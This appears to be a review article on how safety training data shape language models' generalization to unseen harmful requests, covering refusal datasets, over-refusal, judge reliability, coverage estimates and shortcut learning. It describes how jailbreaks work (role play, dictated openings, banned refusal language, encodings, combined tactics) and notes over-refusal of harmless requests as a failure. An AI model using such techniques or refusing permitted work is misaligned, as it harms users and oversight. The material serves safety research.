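# How the Amount, Variety and Difficulty of Safety Training Data Affect Generalization to Unseen Harms

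## Corrective data and what counts as generalization

Safety training teaches a language model not to help with harm. In much of this training, developers look for inputs on which the model fails, or might fail, and write the response it should give to each. They then train the model on these pairs of inputs and responses, which are called corrective data.

No set of pairs can contain every request users will send, so the value of corrective data depends on generalization, meaning how the trained model behaves on inputs left out of the set. Since about 2023, researchers have varied the number, variety and difficulty of corrective examples and measured how models behaved on unseen inputs. Their conclusions often seem to conflict, in many cases because the studies left different things out of training.

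### From pretrained model to chat model

Development begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from a very large collection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public internet text, other datasets and text generated by other models as pretraining data. Before post-training turns it into an assistant, a model does little besides continue text, and it may well respond to a question with more questions.

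The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply an instruction with a finished response and adjust the model to make each word of that response more probable. If all the instructions are ordinary, the model learns to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) read the first 50 responses that one such model, built on Meta's early LLaMA, gave to malicious instructions, and judged 44 of the responses unsafe.

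Their remedy is a very simple form of corrective data. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, had GPT-3.5 write a safe response to each (mostly refusals), and reworded the questions as instructions. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs into 20,000 ordinary ones. A safe response need not be a refusal. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse, but trained the later GPT-5 Thinking to give whatever help it safely could. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) examines this change.

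Corrective data can also be used in preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same input and trains the model to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) built the pairs by sampling several responses to each prompt from the model itself, scoring them for helpfulness and harmfulness, and preferring the ones that did well on both. Some recent recipes, such as the one in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), use safety data in both the supervised and preference stages.

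A third place for corrective data is a guard model, a separate classifier that reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. It trains on labeled examples, whereas a chat model trains on example responses. The training set in *WildGuard* (2024) has 86,759 items, some of which are prompts alone and some prompts with responses. It includes both undisguised and disguised requests, and both harmful and harmless ones. A developer can also change the safeguards around a model without changing the model itself. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model with different safeguards.

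### Number, variety and adversarial difficulty

A harmless example makes the three properties easier to distinguish. Suppose a bookshop wants its chat model never to reveal how a novel ends.

The number of corrective examples is how many the shop collects, such as 50 or 5,000. Variety is how much they differ from one another in topic, wording, format and tactic. Five thousand requests to name the murderer in the same detective story make a large set with almost no variety. A few hundred requests about romances, thrillers and family sagas, some phrased as questions and some as commands, have far more. Adversarial difficulty is how strongly an example is disguised, or optimized, to make the model fail. A customer who asks outright for the ending is making a direct request, which some papers call "vanilla". A request for a crossword whose first answer is the murderer's name is harder. A jailbreak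 is a disguised request for something harmful that gets a safety-trained model to comply.

In real datasets, amount, variety and difficulty tend to change together, which makes experiments hard to interpret. More examples usually bring more topics, but harder examples can be less varied. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that some automated attack methods were good at finding one successful attack but struggled to find a second that differed from it. Developers hope to increase coverage, the share of the inputs a model may receive that resemble something in its corrective data, and the five-thousandth request about the same detective story does not increase it.

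### Why one number is not enough

Most studies report an attack success rate. It is the share of attack attempts that a judge, usually another model, counts as having drawn a harmful response:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful ÷ all attempts

A useless model can get the best possible score if attack success rate is the only measure. Imagine a test with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that resemble them. A model that refuses all 200 has an attack success rate of 0%. A second model that complies with 6 of the harmful requests and refuses 4 of the harmless ones has a worse rate, 6%. Attack success rate leaves out over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look like harmful ones, which is 100% for the first model and 4% for the second.

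A model trained only on harmful examples can learn to refuse harmless requests too. One such model in *WildTeaming at Scale* had an attack success rate of 0.2% on disguised harmful requests, but it also refused 54.4% of harmless requests in similar disguise. The usual remedy is to add contrastive benign examples, which are harmless requests that look like harmful ones or like jailbreaks, paired with helpful answers. Test sets for over-refusal also use harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest, as *ConceptGuard* (2026) describes it, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts.

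Developers now publish rates of over-refusal as well as rates of harmless responses to harmful requests. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single messages without any product instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests and showed no over-refusal. With the instructions it receives on the claude.ai website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% and its over-refusal rate was 0.34%, so a large gain in harmless responses came with a very small rise in over-refusal.

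The choice of judge also affects measured attack success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight common judges to the same outputs from two models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, while others require output that could plausibly do harm. Two of the judges differed on which model was weaker, although human labels showed little difference between the models.

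A judge can mislead without being bad overall. Let *p* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate it reports will on average be

*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and *t* and *f* can differ from one model to the next. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through a case in which two systems are equally vulnerable and the same judge gives them expected rates of 46% and 60%. Large gaps are safer. All eight judges in the comparison by Wan and colleagues agreed on which of two attacks was stronger, by margins of 58 to 91 points. A fall from 60% to 2% within one study probably means something, then, but a gap between 2% in one paper and 5% in another may only reflect the choice of judge.

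### Five levels of held-out test

A held-out test uses inputs that researchers kept out of training. Some held-out tests are much stricter than others, depending on how much their inputs have in common with the training examples.

At the mildest level of generalization, only the wording of the test prompts is new. Researchers produce a large pool of prompts, usually from a single source and often with a language model, then train on most of the pool and test on the rest. The test prompts therefore share their topics, tactics and style with the training data.

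New attack methods are a harder test. The request stays the same, but the disguise comes from a different source. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding safety data to training lowered the attack success rate from 71.0% to 1.7% on held-out jailbreaks from the study's own generator, but only from 66.0% to 14.0% on jailbreak templates that people had written elsewhere. Without the safety data, the outside templates were no harder for the model to resist than the generated jailbreaks.

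The format can change as well. Even a small change, such as from questions to instructions, counts. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained on unsafe questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on instructions, although training on questions helped somewhat. Multi-turn conversations are a bigger change, as are the long records that AI agents produce as they use tools. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested existing guard models on such records. Most of these models had been trained on single messages or short dialogues. Many missed most of the unsafe records, and one reportedly caught fewer than 10%.

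The next kind of generalization is to new harm topics, as when a model trains on fraud and weapons and then faces openly stated requests for disinformation. A similar problem appeared in one of the judges that Wan and colleagues compared, OpenAI's moderation classifier. It has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 harmful responses it missed were answers to misinformation requests.

The most severe level of testing holds out whole kinds of failure from training. In the tests described so far, a user wants something harmful and the model should decline. In a test of deception or scheming, the user may want nothing improper, and the fault is entirely in the model's behavior, such as reporting that a failed operation succeeded.

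The order is a rule of thumb. A clever new way to disguise a harmful request may differ more from the training data than a plain request on a new topic, and real attackers change several things at once.

Placing a test on this ladder also requires knowing what the training data contained, which outsiders do not know for most released models. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately restricted set. They then had a language model check samples of the training data for the failures they meant to hold out. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, mostly by mistake. A simpler check is to find the most similar training input for every test input. *StepGuard* (2026), on guard models for AI agents, reports a highest similarity of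 0.81 between one of its training sets and one benchmark. That figure makes near-copies unlikely, but the two sets could still share a tactic in different words.

### Concept learning and lookup

Two accounts could explain why a model does well on such tests. On the concept-learning account, the model has acquired a general notion of harm, or has tied its refusals to one it already had from pretraining, and applies that notion wherever harm appears. On the lookup account, it responds to inputs based on their resemblance to its training examples. Lookup in this sense works on inputs that differ somewhat from those examples, not only on word-for-word copies, but it fails as the differences grow.

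There is also a possibility in between. A model may have a real but partial concept, one that carries over to new topics and still fails under some disguises. The three make different predictions:

| Held-out test | Concept learning | Lookup | Partial concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wordings, same generator | Few failures | Few failures | Few failures |
| New attack methods | Few failures | Many, unless the method resembles a trained one | Many under certain disguises, few under others |
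| New formats | Few failures | More failures the stranger the format | Few when the harm is plain, more when the format hides it |
| New harm topics | Few failures | Many, even on direct requests | Few on direct requests, more on disguised ones |
| New kinds of failure | Few, if the concept is broad enough | Many failures | Mixed, probably many |

All three accounts predict success in the top row, so the many published successes of this kind do little to decide between them. Failure in the bottom row is evidence that the model lacks a broad concept of harm, but it could still have a narrower one, because a model could understand what makes a *request* harmful without having learned anything about honesty.

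Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones provide another test. A model that has learned a concept of harm should answer them, whereas one that relies on lookup should refuse. Bianchi and colleagues expected that models trained mainly on unsafe instructions might refuse a question about where to shoot a photo, and called this "lexical overfitting." *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also connects false refusals with surface cues, and finds that formulaic openings in the training responses made models more sensitive to those cues.

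Guard models can learn similar shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's data were labeled "unharmful". A guard can do well on such data by treating refusal language as proof that a response is safe, whatever comes after the refusal.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how little a good score on the mildest level may require. They trained a model on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence as the response to the harmful ones. The model learned both responses within about 100 training steps and reproduced them almost word for word on harmful prompts it had never seen. Refusing an unseen prompt is therefore not evidence that a model understands why it should refuse. But the result doesn't establish that the model relied on lookup alone. It still had to distinguish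 harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it may have done so using a general notion of harm learned in pretraining.

With a partial concept, the disguise may keep the model from recognizing the harm, or the model may recognize the harm but fail to refuse. On the second possibility, *HARC* (2026) reports that recognition and refusal correspond to separate patterns of internal activity in some layers of the models it studied, and suggests that certain jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the signal of harm remains. Some behaviour of current models is consistent with either failure. For example, Anthropic's reviewers found Mythos 5.1 slightly more willing than its predecessor, Mythos 5, to voice an extremist persona when the request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

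Corrective training can help show whether a model has a partial concept or is using a loose form of lookup. A single test will rarely separate the two, since both fail on some unfamiliar inputs and handle others. If developers add a few corrective examples of one disguise, all on one topic, and the disguise then stops working on every topic, the model probably had the concept and lacked only the link to that disguise. Lookup is the better description if the disguise stops working only on that topic.

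## What theory predicts about coverage

### The chance of meeting something new

Nobody has a list of the inputs a model will receive, so developers can't measure coverage directly. They can estimate it from a sample. Suppose a developer collects *n* inputs at random, sorts them into types, such as jailbreak tactics, and counts the types that turned up exactly once. If that count is *N*₁, the Good–Turing estimate is

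probability that the next input is of an unseen type ≈ *N*₁ ÷ *n*

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. It works because an input removed from the sample has a type missing from the rest only if that type appeared once, which is true of *N*₁ of the *n* inputs.

Suppose the sample has 10,000 jailbreak attempts that use 1,200 tactics, and 300 of those tactics appear only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt uses a tactic not in the sample is 300 ÷ 10,000, or 3%. If an input counts as covered when its tactic is in the training data, a developer who trains on the whole sample gets about 97% coverage. Another 1,000 attempts would add at most about 30 new tactics.

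This estimate is good for random samples. Its bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, as *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes. The true probability that a new input is of an unseen type also stays close to its average from one sample to the next. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) restates a bound on this variation: the chance that the true probability exceeds its average by *ε* or more is at most e^(−*ε*²*n*). For 10,000 inputs, the chance of exceeding the average by 3 percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 8,000.

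An unseen tactic is not necessarily a successful one. Let *m* be the probability of an unseen type, *a* the model's failure rate on unseen types and *b* its failure rate on types it trained on. The overall failure rate is

*m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

If 3% of attempts use unseen tactics (*m* = 3%) and models fail on 1% of the rest (*b* = 1%), a model that relies on lookup might fail on 60% of the unseen tactics, for an overall failure rate of 2.8%. A model with a good concept of harm might fail on 2% of the unseen tactics, for an overall rate of 1.0%. The two models therefore look fairly similar on a random sample of attempts.

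They differ greatly against an attacker who uses only new tactics, for whom *m* is 100% and the failure rates are 60% and 2%. The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. An attacker violates both parts of this assumption by choosing inputs and changing them after each failure. Corrective training makes this worse because attackers stop using the tactics it blocks, leaving a sample of attacks that few people still try.

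In an early comparison of jailbreaks, attackers succeeded more often if they could choose among attacks. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful prompts. The best single attack succeeded on 94% of the prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4 and 84% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. An attacker who could use whichever attack worked on each prompt would have succeeded on 100% with both models.

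The distribution can shift without any attacker adapting to the defence. *WildTeaming at Scale* found 2,526 clusters of similar tactics in one collection of chat logs, 3,903 in another and 5,688 in the two combined. If the clusters match up across the collections, about 741 appeared in both, and about 70% of those in the first were absent from the second. Many of the absent tactics were probably rare, so the share of prompts in the first collection that used one would be smaller than 70%.

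Developers can respond with adversarial training, which means repeatedly searching for new failures and training on them. Its record in image recognition is discouraging. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes robustness there as largely unsolved after a decade of work.

### Billions of combinations

The 5,688 clusters are only the ingredients. An attacker can use several tactics in one prompt, and the logged prompts had about six on average. The number of ways to choose just three is

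5,688 × 5,687 × 5,686 ÷ 6 = 30,654,795,336

A training set of 50,000 jailbreaks, each with a different set of three tactics, would cover one in every 613,000 possible sets. Prompts with six tactics each contain 20 sets of three, but 50,000 of them would still cover at most 0.003%. Many combinations are surely useless, because some tactics clash and others are nearly the same, but discarding 99.9% of the sets would still leave 30 million. Training on tens of thousands of examples can therefore work only if models generalize across combinations.

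There is a theoretical case that they could. Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, studied tasks made up of *T* steps with *D* options at each step, so that there are *D*^*T* possible tasks. They proved that a learner can master an unseen task, with at least 98% probability, after training on about

*D* × ln(100 × *D* × *T*)

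tasks drawn at random. This is roughly how many tasks it takes for every option to appear at every step. A particular option is missing from a particular step in all *n* training tasks with probability (1 − 1/*D*)^*n*, which is at most e^(−*n*/*D*). There are *D* × *T* possible gaps of this kind, and at the *n* given by the formula their probabilities add up to no more than 1%.

For 5,688 options and three steps, the formula gives about 82,000 training tasks, which a developer could feasibly produce. But jailbreak tactics are not ordered steps, and the proof allows unlimited examples of each training task. The proof also shows only that some learner can do this, not that a language model will.

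Abedsoltan and colleagues trained small models to read strings of 15 zeros and ones and work out whether the number of ones at certain secret positions was odd. Each choice of secret positions was a separate task. After training on about 122 tasks, models got over 95% accuracy on unseen tasks, even when there were thousands. This worked only when the training examples spelled out the intermediate steps; in a smaller version without those steps, accuracy on unseen tasks was barely above chance.

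Which tasks the researchers left out of training mattered more than how many. With 10-character strings and three secret positions, they removed every task that used both position 4 and position 6, and accuracy on those tasks was still 96.2%. They then removed every task with position 5 as the second of the three. Accuracy fell to 45.6%, about chance, even though the model had seen position 5 as the first or third. By analogy, a model might resist a new pair of familiar tactics and still fail when a familiar tactic appears in an unfamiliar place.

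*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as swapping parts of an input that were interchangeable in the training data. If two fragments lead to the same output in several shared contexts, a learner may treat them as equivalent in a new context. Pattern matching can handle an unseen input if a chain of such swaps connects it to a training example.

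They trained models from scratch on two-step problems built from random tables, which left the models almost nothing to exploit except these swaps. On inputs out of reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, no matter how long the models trained. Inputs within reach were easier to learn when more shared contexts supported the swap. The data needed to get all such combinations right grew as the number of symbols raised to the power 2.26, so doubling the symbols required almost five times as many examples. Making the model about 20 times larger did not change the exponent.

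The two results are compatible, because the secret-position problem has a regularity that holds everywhere and random tables don't. Jailbreaks have one too, since whether a request is harmful usually depends on what it asks for, not on its disguise. Chang and colleagues list this kind of regularity, in which part of the input never affects the answer, among the things that could let a learner go beyond pattern matching. A model that learned to ignore disguises in general would not need to see the billions of combinations.

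Results from combined attacks suggest that the models of 2023 had not learned this. Wei and colleagues tested three simple attacks on Claude v1.3, which succeeded on 0%, 16% and 38% of prompts. Combined, they succeeded on 66%, more than the sum of the three rates. On GPT-4 the combination succeeded on 56%, more than any single attack but less than their sum. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports a small test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in which a single tactic produced harmful output in one of seven harm categories and a combination did so in five.

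### How variety removes a shortcut

A model learns to ignore a feature only if its training data shows that the feature doesn't matter. The bookshop in the earlier example wants its model never to reveal an ending. Its first training set has 100 requests for spoilers, all about detective stories and all containing the word "murderer". It also has 100 harmless requests without the word. A model could learn either to refuse whenever an answer would give away the ending or to refuse whenever a request contains "murderer". Both rules get every example right, so nothing in the data favours the first, and 5,000 more examples of the same kind would not help.

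The shop then varies the data:

| Training set | Spoiler requests with the word | Harmless requests with the word | Accuracy of the word rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective stories only | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% |
| Many genres of spoiler | 20 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 60% |
| Many genres, plus harmless uses of the word | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |

In the second set, the word rule misses 80 spoiler requests, so the model has to learn something else as well. But every request in that set containing "murderer" is still a spoiler request, so the model may keep refusing any request with the word, including one from a customer who wants a novel narrated by a murderer. The word stops indicating whether a request is for a spoiler only in the third set, which adds contrastive benign examples.

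Pooling several narrow datasets does not guarantee variety. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had learned one instruction from one camera angle and a second instruction from another. When given the second instruction at the first angle, it carried out the first instruction, because it had learned to use the camera angle to identify the dataset and choose the task.

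Their measure of this problem is the normalized mutual information between the features that should determine the action and those that should not. It runs from 0, when the two are independent, to 1, when each fully reveals the other. For two equally large datasets that share no values of either kind of feature, it equals

4 ÷ (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety inside the datasets, measured as entropy in bits. If each dataset has one camera angle and one instruction, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common angles and four equally common instructions in each, *C* is 8 and the measure is still a third. More variety inside separate datasets weakens the shortcut but never quite removes it. To remove it, the datasets have to overlap, so that the same instructions appear from the same angles in both. A developer who takes harmful requests from one source and harmless ones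 from another runs the same risk, since the style of the source can give away the label.

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed such shortcuts forming in language models during safety training by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and learns from a score. For about the first 40 steps, the model's refusals depended increasingly on the chat template, the fixed markers that surround a user's message. They then came to depend more on sensitive words. After about 100 steps, nearly every response earned full marks, leaving little to learn from. This is a good reason to doubt that more of the same data would have helped.

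To counter the word shortcut, the researchers found the words that most affected refusals and wrote harmless requests around them. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on these contrastive benign examples cut over-refusal from 74.3% to 28.7%, while the average rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 99.9% to 98.4%. However, varying one feature can push a model toward another that the developer has left constant, and this model became more dependent on the template. Removing the template now lowered its safety score by 12.9 points, compared with 6.5 before. When the researchers also trained it to give the same response with the template hidden, the drop shrank to 3.6 points and over-refusal stayed low, at 31.0%.

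The responses need variety too. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) attributes false refusals to pairing varied prompts with near-identical refusals, not to a lack of data. The same holds for guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* tested a guard trained on WildGuard's one-sided refusal labels by adding a sentence to harmful responses. The guard missed 37.7% of these responses when the sentence was a refusal, compared with 0.7% when it was neutral. Two guards trained on a wider range of safe responses missed about 5% with a refusal added, close to their rates for neutral sentences. The guards also differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the theory but doesn't isolate the cause.

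### Irrelevant features and edge cases

Rewording requests and adding borderline ones both broaden a training set, but they teach different things. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former researcher on neural networks, explains the difference with a network that learns to recognize forks. Varying the lighting, viewing angle and surface pattern teaches the network to ignore these features, which don't make something a fork. The number of tines does matter, and a network trained on forks with three to five tines may well go wrong on an object with two or six. Varying the lighting won't fix that. Someone has to add such objects to the training set and decide whether they count as forks.

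In the bookshop, a customer might ask for the ending in Spanish, in a rude tone or at the bottom of a long email. A language model can easily generate thousands of variations in irrelevant features like these. Edge cases include a customer who asks whether the dog survives, one who asks whether a romance ends happily, and one who wants to discuss the last scene of a 400-year-old play. For these, the shop has to decide what counts as a spoiler. If the training data contains no such decisions, a model could learn to ignore every irrelevant feature and still misjudge what counts as a spoiler.

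The post is mainly about decisions more serious than whether to refuse a request, such as those in which a model could escape its developer's control, reinterpret its own goals or gain influence over people. It proposes training directly on scenarios that involve such decisions, with the surrounding details varied widely, because good behaviour on small tasks may not extend to them.

This argument rests on an analogy rather than an experiment, and its author acknowledges that broader data might only give false confidence. If a few examples teach a model to profess one set of goals while its other training rewards another, a model that reasons well could conclude that the examples were wrong. The author also concedes that categories with sharp boundaries are easier to generalize. This weakens the analogy because people disagree far more about what is harmful than about what is a fork.

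### Two explanations of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, which have different implications for coverage. The first, mismatched generalization, occurs when a model can understand a kind of input that its safety training did not cover. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety training data, so a model learns obscure formats and encodings in which it was never trained to refuse. The second, competing objectives, occurs when safety conflicts with something else the model learned to do, such as following instructions or continuing text naturally. An attack of this type adds harmless-looking instructions that the model can't easily follow while refusing.

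The researchers tested the second idea by changing the part of each attack that was supposed to create the conflict. One attack, which dictated an agreeable opening for the response, succeeded on 22% of prompts with GPT-4, and on 6% when the opening was a neutral greeting instead. Another, which forbade the usual language of refusal, succeeded on 25%, and on none when the researchers reversed its rules.

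One test of mismatched generalization used requests written in a standard text encoding. The attack worked on 3% of prompts against GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoding, and on 34% against GPT-4, which could. The more capable model was more vulnerable because it had gained an ability that its safety training apparently did not cover.

The explanations overlap, though. With GPT-4, encoding only the request worked on 9% of prompts and asking only for an encoded answer worked on 6%, so most of the effect needed both. If unfamiliar input were the whole explanation, encoding the request alone should have worked nearly as well as doing both. An encoded answer may also weaken refusal the way a dictated opening does, by making the model's usual refusal an unlikely continuation. Wei and colleagues could not see the companies' training data either, so they had to infer what it lacked.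 *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) later tried to refine both hypotheses by mapping attacks onto the domains of language that a model's training covers.

Mismatched generalization is the failure that more data could fix, at least in principle. A developer who knows that a model can read some encoding can add harmful requests in that encoding to the training data. Wei and colleagues doubted that developers could ever cover every case, because each larger model gains abilities that nobody has listed, and abilities combine. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The counting argument supports them if models learn each format separately, but it is much weaker if models learn to ignore format. In *DeShortcut-Align*, ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave an average rate of successful defence of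 82.7% against three automated attack methods, and adding the two remedies for shortcuts raised it to 91.7%. The attack methods were new to the model, so training seems able to reduce at least some of the mismatch without examples of each attack.

Wei and colleagues argued that more data would not fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training optimizes. Some simple mathematics makes the argument more exact. Reinforcement learning for chat models commonly includes a penalty, of strength *β*, for moving away from a reference model. If refusing a harmful request earns *g* more reward than complying, the best possible model under this objective has

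odds of complying = odds in the reference model × e^(−*g*/*β*)

Let *g*/*β* be 7, which divides the odds of complying by about 1,100. If the reference model favours complying by 10 to 1, the trained model complies about 0.9% of the time. Suppose an attack makes refusal so unnatural that the reference model favours complying by 10,000 to 1. The trained model then complies about 90% of the time, even though it has optimized its objective perfectly. More examples would bring a real model closer to this optimum but would not change the optimum.

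But developers choose the reference model as well as the reward. The reference model has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, and corrective examples at that stage can lower the odds of a harmful response before reinforcement learning starts. Those examples would have to include cases where following harmless-looking instructions conflicts with safety. Adding more direct harmful requests would do little.

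Claude v1.3 provides some evidence that targeted data can work against attacks of this kind, but also that its effect is limited. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role play, which relies heavily on competing objectives. One popular role-play attack succeeded on 75% of prompts with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play frame, and other attacks still worked on it. It had probably learned to recognize the frame rather than to prioritize safety when instructions conflict.

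## Adding safety examples in increasing numbers

The most direct way to study the amount of corrective data is to add more from the same source. Bianchi and colleagues did this with three models that nobody had deliberately trained for safety: LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Falcon with 7 billion. They kept the same 20,000 general instructions and increased the number of safety instructions in six steps from 100 to 2,000. The models are long out of date, but later studies still use the dataset and copy the design.

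### From 100 examples to 2,000

The researchers wrote or collected five sets of harmful prompts, with 40 to 178 prompts in each. The sets covered malicious instructions, requests for hateful text, loaded instructions on controversial subjects, physically dangerous advice and harmful questions. A classifier scored the responses from 0 (harmless) to 4, and the researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool as a second check.

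Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, about 0.5% of the training data, and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. All three models followed a similar pattern. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, the smaller LLaMA got 77.16% right without safety examples and 77.09% with 2,000.

Over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. Bianchi and colleagues measured it with 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, such as questions about killing weeds or killing time. After training with 2,000 safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave an overcautious response to more than half of them. Most of the gain in safety had come by 1,000 examples, so the second thousand added little except more over-refusal. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few examples resembling the XSTest prompts, a gap that contrastive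 benign examples fill.

*DataRx* (2026) found much the same trade-off when fine-tuning three newer models, which already had safety training, on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. With one source of safety data, a small share cut attack success sharply, but a larger share sometimes raised it again. The paper tentatively attributes this to the model overfitting to the chosen examples, which covered too few kinds of risk.

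In the LLaMA experiments, the number of safety examples and their share of the data rose together. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied only the share, using a small model that a Brazilian laboratory trained from scratch in Portuguese. The study kept 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful responses fixed and raised general data from 10% to 50% of the mix. Over-refusal on 34 harmless prompts fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts at 10% general data and 14 at 50%, a difference too small to mean much.

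The share of general data can't be the whole explanation, though, because it was 91% in the largest LLaMA mixture, and the model trained on that mixture still over-refused on more than half the test. The 280 helpful responses in the Portuguese mix may account for some of the difference, since they included answers to sensitive but harmless requests, such as how to help a friend in a crisis. An earlier version of the model, trained on half as many helpful responses, refused some of these requests. The two studies also used different models and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

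### Questions, instructions and opinions

The safety instructions began as questions, so Bianchi and colleagues could train models on the same requests as questions, as instructions, or as an even mixture of the two.

Safety training on a mixture of questions and instructions worked about as well against harmful instructions as training on instructions alone, while training on questions alone did worse. The two formats differed only in grammar, so a model with a general concept of harm should have handled both equally well. The general training data may have contributed to the failure. It consisted mostly of instructions with helpful responses, so a model that saw harmful requests only as questions could learn that instructions should always be followed. The fix is easy in this case because a language model can quickly reword questions as instructions, but a developer has to know which formats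 to include.

In a related test, the researchers asked whether a hateful claim was true, and even the model without safety data tended to disagree. When they told it to write an argument for the same claim, it complied. It had apparently learned from its other training that the claim was objectionable, but had not learned to decline requests based on it.

Bianchi and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They focused on direct requests because these are the most common, and they expected experts to get past their models. They also did not hold out any harm topics. The test prompts came from different sources than the training examples, which is somewhat stricter than testing new wordings from a single generator, but both covered the same kinds of harm. The finding that a few hundred examples are enough therefore applies to direct requests on mostly familiar topics. Other researchers have needed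 far more data to defend against jailbreaks.

### Choosing better examples

If a few hundred random safety examples provide most of the improvement in safety, a smaller number of well-chosen ones might do the same. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested two ways of choosing examples from an expanded version of the LLaMA safety data. One took equal numbers from each category of harm. The other kept only refusals of harmful instructions, leaving out the dataset's other safe responses, such as harmless answers to harmless requests. They trained Llama 2 7B on the chosen examples and 20,000 general instructions. Without any safety examples, the model's average harm score on 700 prompts was 2.37 out of 4.

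| Safety examples added | Random | Balanced by category | Balanced, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The number of examples made the most difference. Between 150 and 250 random examples, the score fell by about 0.0053 per example. At that rate, balancing the categories at 150 examples lowered the score about as much as adding 30 random examples, and balancing plus refusals about as much as adding 55. At 500 examples, the advantage had almost disappeared. A random draw of that size probably includes most categories, so the experiment compares a varied set with a slightly more varied one. A comparison with 150 examples from a single category would be a much stronger test of variety.

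The paper's abstract reports that 0.05% more data reduces harmfulness by up to 41%. The 41% matches a score of 1.39 with 100 examples, but adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%, ten times the stated amount. The score also comes from a single run of a third selection method, which picks refusals by their similarity to known examples of each category. That method did slightly worse with 150 examples, at 1.44, so the 41% is probably partly due to luck. Selecting 100 examples at random already reduced harmfulness by 22%.

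Pham and colleagues also tested disguised requests. The attack success rate fell from an estimated 58% without safety data to 27.4% with 150 random examples and 7.1% with 1,000. The balanced refusals lowered it further at every size, to 20.4% with 150 examples and 6.3% with 1,000. Training on mostly direct requests can evidently protect a weak model against some existing jailbreaks, but Pham and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the trained model.

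Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, put more effort into the quality of each example. Their dataset has 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before answering. They began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek's R1 model then reasoned through each one, guided by the relevant safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results on three criteria, and only 2,368 got full marks on all of them. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly dropping examples from the most common sources and harm categories.

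They trained five models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rate of safe responses on four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 93.3%, and its rate on the one made up of jailbreaks rose from 50.0% to 87.6%. The same model also shows how much the parts of the recipe contributed:

- **Quantity:** with SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models, 1,000 random examples gave an average of 67.1% and all 40,000 gave 70.6%.
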